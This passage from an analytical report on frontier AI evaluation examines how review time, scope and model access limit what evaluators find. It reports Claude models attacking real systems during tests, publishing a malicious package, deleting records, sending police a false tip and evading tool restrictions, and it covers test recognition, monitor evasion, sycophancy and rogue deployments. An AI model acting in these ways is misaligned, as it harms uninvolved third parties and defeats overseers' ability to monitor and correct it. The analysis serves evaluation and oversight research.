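Longer tasks have a different drawback, which is the human time needed to measure them. At the faster of the two growth rates METR has considered, time horizons double every four months. To keep up for one year, a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours would have to reach 128 hours. If three people each completed 20 tasks of that length, the work would take 7,680 hours, or nearly four years for one person. Another year at the same rate would multiply those hours by eight again. METR can estimate some task lengths instead of measuring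 them, which takes much less work but adds to the kind of error that ErnestScribbler found.

Developers have run into the same limit with their own tests. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that confidently ruling out its next capability thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores meant to show whether it had crossed them, so the company also asked 18 of its heaviest internal users whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, and none thought it could. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a similar survey and on staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. The company had far longer with both models than any outsider, so a lack of access time can't explain its shift from test scores to staff judgment.

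By September 2026, METR's pre-release reviews had changed from the Codex-Max evaluation, which used 170 tasks. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, and METR described it as preliminary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on one of those five tasks, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

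Doubling the ten-day window would have given METR more time for questions and for grading open-ended work, but not a supply of harder tasks. Evaluators need time to prepare those in the months before they get the model. Deeper access to the developer is another option, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the October 2026 assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

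## What fixed scopes leave out

More time and harder tasks help reveal a failure only if the assessment covers it. An agreed scope sets the risks, model version, access, tools and length of each interaction. It also sets, often implicitly, who plays the user and whether the developer's internal use of the model counts. Any of these choices can reduce the detection rate for some failures to zero.

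### Seven limits and the failures they hide

Evaluators mostly measure the harms on an agreed list of risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies. Nine of them track only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Other harms are found only if somebody happens to notice them. In a risk report on its models from summer 2025, for example, Anthropic considered only sabotage, meaning a model's own actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It left out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harm that people cause on purpose. That scope is sensible for a sabotage report, but the report's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to the models as a whole.

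Assessing a fixed model version can miss failures that come from a combination of changes evaluators never saw together. Extra time can make this worse. If evaluators spend four weeks on an early checkpoint while the developer keeps training, they may thoroughly assess a version that nobody will use.

The harness and tools are a limit because a model without a browser can't misuse a website, however badly it would behave with one.

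A longer review window does not make up for a cap on the length of each interaction. If a failure appears only after ten hours of continuous work, one-hour runs will miss it no matter how many there are. Conversations have the same problem. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

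Testers also differ from the public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A language used by 1% of them would have five million users, and testers who write only in English would never see a safeguard fail in it. None of the cases below depended on language, so logic supports this limit more than evidence does. There is better evidence that the way people use a model changes over time. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, a use its tests had not prioritized.

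Assessments usually happen because a model is about to be launched publicly. Staff may have used the model for weeks before the assessment, possibly with fewer safeguards and more access to internal systems. If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may never assess it at all.

### How much of the model evaluators can see

Researchers have worked out the seventh limit, access, in the most detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access includes the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a query) and the gradients (how the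 result would change if those numbers changed).

Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the information and time that evaluators get, to make three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries and outputs, raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version that refuses nothing, filters that evaluators can switch off | Also fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, sampling controls, token probabilities, filter responses | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters |
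| Information | System prompt, training topics, brief claims about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

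By that measure, none of the evaluators in the previous section's table of review windows got even the lowest level in full, although METR got much of AL1's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and their results depend on how well they write prompts. They also can't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. They need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that comes up once in 10,000 tries, whereas a tester who can read token probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact wording directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

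The evidence on white-box access comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In those models, researchers have found harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing missed entirely. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026, so how much these methods would add on the largest models is partly a guess.

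Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access can partly make up for a short review window, but also that one kind of access can't replace another. These claims are compatible. Token probabilities save time on measurements evaluators already planned to make, but the saved time won't help a black-box tester find a well-hidden backdoor. More information can also be useless in a short review if evaluators don't have time to read it.

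### Apollo's argument about models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access to catch one kind of failure, in which a deceptive model recognises tests and behaves well until its release. Evaluators can catch some cases by reading the model's reasoning, but only if the model writes down that it suspects a test.

Apollo and OpenAI tested whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access could not have run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

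A model's suspicions that it is being tested are harder to catch when it never writes them down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8% and, by reading the model's activations, unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5%. An evaluator who could see only the model's written reasoning would have missed most of these suspicions.

Apollo asks for access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also wants developers to give outside evaluators the access their own evaluators had, unless the developers can show that it is unnecessary.

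Apollo does this kind of evaluation professionally, so it has an interest in the answer. The o3 figures also show that a tester without deeper access would still have seen covert actions in 13.2% of cases. In that experiment, editing the reasoning corrected a rate by a factor of about 1.8 but did not uncover a new kind of failure. The argument for deeper access is stronger when a model recognises nearly every test, since a black-box tester might then see no misbehaviour. Apollo faced a similar situation with Claude Opus 4.6, when it decided against a formal assessment.

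### Would four times as long have found it?

One way to tell whether a review missed a failure because of its time limit or its scope is to ask whether the same team, with the same scope and methods, would have found it in four times the time. Four is convenient because it extends a five-day review to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

If the team had a 10% chance of finding the failure in the original window, quadrupling the time raises it to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). A 50% chance rises to 94%, but a zero chance stays at zero. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge is an easy case to judge, because nobody had passed every level after five days and four people had after seven. Most cases are harder to judge, since nobody reruns an old review to see what it would have found with more time.

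Some failures need a third category, because testers noticed a problem and the developer released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI realised something was wrong, and it began withdrawing the update the next day.

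OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more of its tone than of sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over the testers' impressions. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

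Four times as much automated testing would not have helped, because none of the tests measured sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. If that training taught the model to please users, a longer A/B test would only have gathered more evidence that it pleased them, and might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

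The version limit also contributed. In OpenAI's early assessment, each of several changes had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

The testers' unease belongs in the third category, though it may not have been a useful warning. OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention, but this is easier to say in hindsight. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, OpenAI could have learned very little from their unease.

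OpenAI confirmed that the behaviour occurred and that its review failed. It wrote that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and risky conduct. This does not establish that the update injured anyone.

### Long runs on the open internet

Between January and July 2026, several Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

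Anthropic counts four incidents across seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden marker from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

The worst incident shows what a long interaction can add. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a software package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and needed an email address to register. It first tried to pay for a phone number, using credentials for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email provider, registered, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. An evaluator who stopped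 the run at the failed payment would have recorded an odd, failed attempt to buy a phone number.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

These facts come from Anthropic, which has published the Mythos 5 transcript and notified the organisations affected. Its explanation for the attacks is less certain. It attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that would stop it from continuing. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, even with full access to the model. Their analysis of the model's internals only weakly suggested that what Mythos 5 wrote might not match its internal state.

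#### A gap in the scenarios

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved within its boundaries. Anthropic would probably have missed the misbehaviour even if it had run four times as many of the old tests.

Anthropic later built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs have a 96% chance of showing the problem at least once. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30% of runs, so ten runs would have a 97% chance. Once somebody had thought of the scenario, finding the failure took hardly any time. The rates may not carry over to the real world, because this exercise really was a simulation.

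The misbehaviour came to light because the testing partner had accidentally gone outside the planned scope. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Isolation would have protected the companies that Claude attacked, but Anthropic would not have learned how the models behaved when they were not isolated.

#### Evidence that nobody had read

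One incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before the model's release on 5 February. Anthropic identified the incident in August. Anthropic had the evidence in its records before launch, but this kind of exercise measures whether a model gets the marker, so a successful break-in can look like a good score.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed other transcripts with internet access, including the one containing the Opus 4.6 incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. More review time before launch would have helped only if someone had also decided to look for break-ins.

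Access to the model's reasoning didn't always help the reviewer. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it had accepted the model's written claims that everything was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Evaluators who ask for raw reasoning, as Apollo does, therefore also need to check the actions without it.

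#### An explanation that changed with more time

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

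More time changed the conclusion here, although Anthropic also used the weeks to apply methods such as rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts. METR's independent investigation covers just seven runs, and the agreement initially gives it eight weeks and allows extensions. That is four times as long as the ten business days METR had for each of two whole models in September.

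#### A small warning before release

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included exercises meant to teach the model to stop when it hits a legitimate barrier. The second did not, and its alignment scores were slightly worse, though the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

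As with GPT-4o, evidence that people liked the model better outweighed a weak warning. Whether more time would have helped depends on where the variation came from. If it came from sampling, four times as many test runs would have halved the random error and might have made the difference clear. If it came from differences between training runs, testing the same two versions for longer would have helped little, and Anthropic would have had to train more versions.

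### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less severe cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

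One case has confirmation from outside Anthropic, because the Philadelphia police disclosed it themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

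Readers have only Anthropic's word for the rest, including its judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. Readers therefore can't estimate how often Claude does these things, or how many more cases a longer search might find.

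Four times as many runs would have produced more actions like the false tip, but not necessarily more findings. Anthropic found most of the cases by widening a search. Starting in July, its reviewers concentrated on cybersecurity tests. They then included other runs with possible internet access, looking first for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins. When they found none, they looked for milder ones. The findings were limited at first by what anyone was looking for, and later partly by time. The search was still under way in October, when Anthropic was also scanning its own everyday use of Claude.

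### Failures inside the developer

One of the break-ins involved an unreleased Anthropic research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided it was on a complete replica. It got into one outside system and stopped immediately when it realised its mistake. Anthropic thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

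This model was being tested, not used by staff in their everyday work. OpenAI's model for long-running tasks is a closer case, because its new kinds of failure were found during limited internal use. Running more of the existing evaluations would probably have missed these failures too, since OpenAI had to build new ones.

Internal cases like these are a poor fit for a review that starts with a launch date. If no launch is planned, outside evaluators may get no review window at all, in which case a policy of making windows four times longer would not help.

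### Sorting the cases

| What the review missed | Would the same scope with four times the time have found it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, in automated and A/B tests | No, because no test measured it | Scope: list of risks |
| GPT-4o's behaviour, as expert testers sensed it | They had already noticed something | Found but not acted on |
| Mythos 5's willingness to attack real systems | Probably not, because the scenario was missing | Scope: tools and length of interaction |
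| The biased reasoning behind the break-ins | Probably; six more weeks changed the conclusion | Time |
| Worse alignment scores in the chosen version of Mythos 5 | Anthropic had already seen a small difference | Found but not acted on, perhaps for lack of time |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Probably not, until reviewers looked for them | Scope: what counted as a finding |
| Failures of OpenAI's long-running model | Probably not | Scope: setting and length of interaction |

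Most of the cases in the table involve scope limits, but they are not a fair sample because they became public only when something went visibly wrong or a company decided to publish. If a review ends too early to find a failure and nobody triggers it later, the miss goes unreported. The late successes in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge suggest that safeguard tests, which have narrow, well-defined goals, often miss failures because they end too soon.

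The categories also overlap. A tester with an extra month might have thought of the missing cybersecurity exercise, and scope agreements seldom stop testers from coming up with ideas outside the scope. But a longer window produces new ideas only if evaluators have permission and a reason to use the time that way.

### The case for keeping scopes fixed

A fixed test lets evaluators compare models. To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each on a series of models and scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.7 and 1.6. The real incidents were much harder to compare because they involved different models in different situations. A weakness of the fixed test is that worse scores don't always go with reported attacks. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, but Anthropic has reported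 no comparable attack by most of them, possibly because they were less capable.

Clear boundaries can also prevent harm during the test. Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack a real company because it could reach the company's network. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clients of penetration testers set boundaries for a similar reason. They can authorise attacks on their own networks, but neither a client nor a developer can authorise attacks on third parties such as the Philadelphia police, who had not agreed to take part in an AI evaluation.

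Rijo reports that Anthropic responded to the website incidents by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably. This is a reasonable way to protect outsiders, but while access is off, the company's evaluators can't see how Claude behaves on live websites, where the failures occurred.

Wider access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, or misuse a version that refuses nothing. If an evaluator leaks details of a safety filter, attackers could use them. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire and inviting them to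 work on site. Other industries use similar precautions, which makes this plausible, but their experience is not a trial with a frontier model.

Experts are also scarce. Someone at the developer has to set up the precautions and answer the evaluators' questions, often just before a launch. Outside evaluators have few people to spare. With a fixed scope, they can write their experiments before they get the model, while an open-ended search is harder to prepare for.

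These are good reasons to fix part of an assessment in advance. The case for fixing all of it is weaker, because evaluators could run the same standard tests on every model and still have a few days to investigate anything that looks strange.

### Open-ended testing in company safety frameworks

Companies rarely commit to searching for kinds of risk they haven't already identified. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None described a process for finding them.

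Companies also gave little justification for leaving known risks off the list. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere said it excluded autonomy and self-replication because research on their likelihood is still immature. That is a fair objection to setting a precise threshold, but a poor reason not to assess these risks, because companies have the least evidence of safety for risks that are little studied.

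OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk on their lists, and one is that the risk must be measurable. This keeps the lists practical, but it also excludes a new kind of failure until someone has worked out how to test for it.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments rather than what companies do. They also work for or with SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Some open-ended testing happens without a commitment. OpenAI's experts chat with each new model to see how it feels to use, and Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

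Outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never promised to continue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed in a blog post to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when the A/B tests look good, but breaking that commitment presumably wouldn't carry the same penalty.

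## Changes to the review that would find more

A review can find more if the evaluators do more work, raise their detection rates, examine more of the system or start at a different time, but some of these changes help much more than others. In the earlier example of a model with 140 flaws, a team that works for 20 days expects to find 33. Doubling the effort raises that to 44. With a method ten times as good at finding the 100 rare flaws, the team would expect to find 62 in the original 20 days. The example also had 50 flaws that appear only when the model can browse the web, so a team testing it without web access would find none of them. If web access made them as easy to find as the harder flaws, another 20 days' work would find about 32.

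These detection rates are invented, so a real review might gain more or less than this. Better methods may not exist yet, but a developer can nearly always offer more time.

### Waiting periods

A proposal from November 2026 would make developers wait 10 days, and eventually 90, before using a new model internally. In the example, a team that works the whole time expects 24 findings in 10 days and 56 in 90. Making the wait nine times longer yields 2.4 times as many findings and leaves 84 of the 140 flaws unfound.

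The best evidence for a minimum wait is that testers find some things late. A 10-day wait would have been long enough for the first successes in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, but not for the GPT-4 capabilities that one tester said took two months to find. A wait also helps only if someone is testing during it. METR had no published time horizons for several models that were already public, so evaluators would probably struggle to fill 90 days with testing for every new model.

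It matters a good deal when the wait begins. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release without also delaying development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back for four months when the post appeared. During such a delay, the developer can keep using the model, including to build the next one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that a model can cause harm inside the company and that thieves can steal its weights. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

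A waiting period before internal use would address most of this, though not theft. It is harder to enforce than a wait before launch, because outsiders can see when a model launches but not when staff start using it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the date internal use began as one of the most useful facts in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

The main objection to a 90-day wait is that a developer who waits alone falls behind. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the faster of the rates METR has considered, rivals who didn't wait could have models that handle tasks about 1.7 times as long after 90 days. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, but it would still delay the benefits to users. A fixed wait would also be as long for a minor update as for a major advance.

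### Earlier access to checkpoints

Evaluators who see a model during training can debug their harness and learn how the model reacts to their usual tests well before launch. Apollo Research might have managed a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 if it had learned a month or two earlier that the model kept recognising tests, assuming the early checkpoints also recognised them.

Early findings are also easier to act on. Under a plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, the developer looks for signs of misalignment, tries to identify the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Doing this just before a launch would mean discarding more work and probably missing the launch date.

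This approach can select a model that is good at passing the tests. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, and each retrained version is still misaligned. After five tries, there is a 41% chance that at least one version has passed. Anthropic's plan partly accounts for this by calling for a different approach if the checks keep failing in consistent ways. Outside evaluators could also keep some tests secret until the final version is ready.

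The other objection is that an early checkpoint may have different flaws from the released model. The early work is still useful, because evaluators can check a known flaw much faster than they can discover one. If they find 40 flaws in the checkpoint and 28 survive further training, they might need only a day or two to identify those 28, and can spend the rest of the review testing what the training added.

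Longer access also gives outsiders more time to leak something. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably want stronger precautions before sharing a model for months.

### More than one team

A second team adds effort, and if it works differently from the first, it is also more likely than the first to catch some flaws, as bug bounties suggest. AI reviews provide some direct evidence for this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected that more had gone undetected.

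In another case, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and they also found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises show that newcomers can quickly find problems in systems that the developer's staff know well, though not that newcomers do better than those staff would have done with three extra weeks.

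Two teams working independently will duplicate some work. Giving them different areas would prevent this, but it would also remove the overlap in findings that can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. A sensible compromise would be for both teams to review the same areas independently for the first week, record which flaws both found, and then pool their findings and divide up the remaining work.

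The main cost is people, because qualified evaluators are scarce and each extra team also takes up the time of the developer's staff.

### Automated auditing

An automated auditor is an AI model that searches for misbehaviour, either by inventing scenarios to test another model or by reading records of that model's work. It can do far more of this work than people can. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins by its models, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. One person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 700 years of full-time work. An automated audit would also have caught GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release.

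People still have to check what the auditor flags. Suppose a million transcripts contain ten real cases, and the auditor catches eight of them but wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. Someone then has to read about 1,000 false alarms to confirm eight findings. At ten minutes each, that is roughly four weeks' work for one person. An auditor with a higher threshold for flagging would save most of that time but probably miss more real cases.

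The most serious objection is that the auditor may have blind spots that extra computing power won't remove. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation would presumably have made the same mistake on any number of similar transcripts. Using a model from a different developer as the auditor should help, though models trained on similar text may be fooled in the same ways.

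Evaluators can measure an auditor's detection rate by planting known misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts. Some transcripts should contain several planted cases, because AI reviewers tend to miss more when a transcript has several. But the measured rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the evaluators thought to plant.

### Bounties after release

A bounty after release brings in people whom no review could have hired. The Amazon researchers who got past Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards show what such outsiders can add. Anthropic's original classifier bounty offered rewards of up to $15,000, and delaying a frontier model's launch by a day would cost far more. Paying staff to check the reports adds to the cost of a bounty.

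Once the model is public, bounty hunters are in a race with attackers. If bounty hunters search for nine hours for every hour that attackers do, and both are equally skilled, the bounty hunters find a given flaw first 90% of the time. That rate is good enough for a flaw that makes a model give rude answers, but far too low for one that lets people get instructions for making a weapon. A developer also can't fix copies of a model whose weights it has published.

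Bounty hunters test only what the public can use, so they can't find failures that occur only inside the developer's organization. The main danger is that a developer will use a planned bounty to justify a shorter review before release. That is reasonable only for flaws that do little damage before someone reports them.

### Assessing a company over time

Some risks depend on how a company uses its models as much as on the models themselves. A periodic assessment examines a company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to launch anything. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff.

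#### METR's pilot with four companies

METR piloted a periodic assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential details METR could publish, and METR wrote a joint public report.

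In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very robust. This question would have been hard to answer in an ordinary review of a single model, because the answer depends partly on each company's security.

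The pilot was less useful for holding individual companies to account. Because participants could leave silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions. Few evaluators have been so open about this kind of pressure.

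METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If assessments come eight months apart, a model that enters internal use at a random time will wait four months on average for the next one. At the faster growth rate, time horizons would double in those four months. A company that starts using a much stronger model should therefore be assessed again without waiting for the next regular assessment.

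#### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR had by then spent nine weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and used staff time equal to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, nearly 14 times as much as a ten-day review by one researcher.

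Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. The assessment is therefore evidence of what outsiders can learn from records and interviews, but it provides little evidence of what they could find with the same access if they also tested the models.

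METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger thezvi, who had criticised the review of Opus 4.6, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including the unreleased models raised the benchmark-based estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the range of METR's estimates under different assumptions, from 1.1 to 2.9.

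The private information mattered more for judging whether Anthropic had passed one of its own early-warning thresholds. The company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Another month of testing the public models could hardly have revealed how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

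#### Reviewing the developer's reasoning

Outsiders can also find problems without such deep access by checking a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence had emerged since Opus 4.6's release that the model couldn't automate research.

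More testing of the model before launch might have supplied some of that evidence, but it wouldn't have corrected the survey. A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can spot faults like these with little effort, but has to take most of the facts on trust. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though Anthropic made no redactions.

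#### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

The November assessment had the opposite problem, because METR saw a great deal but could not publish most of its best evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

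Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and keeping such methods secret might even be good for safety. But secrecy also serves the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced each redaction. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government agency or second evaluator with access to the unredacted version could check METR's judgement without revealing the methods to competitors.

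In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks most company claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so investigators should focus on producing new evidence. Publishing it would let companies learn from each other and let outside scientists form their own views. It would also help people tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one.

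An evaluator who insists on publishing everything may get less access. Apollo's principle that outside evaluators should normally get the same access as the developer's own is a clear starting point for negotiating what they see, but they also have to negotiate what they can publish.

#### Who pays the evaluators

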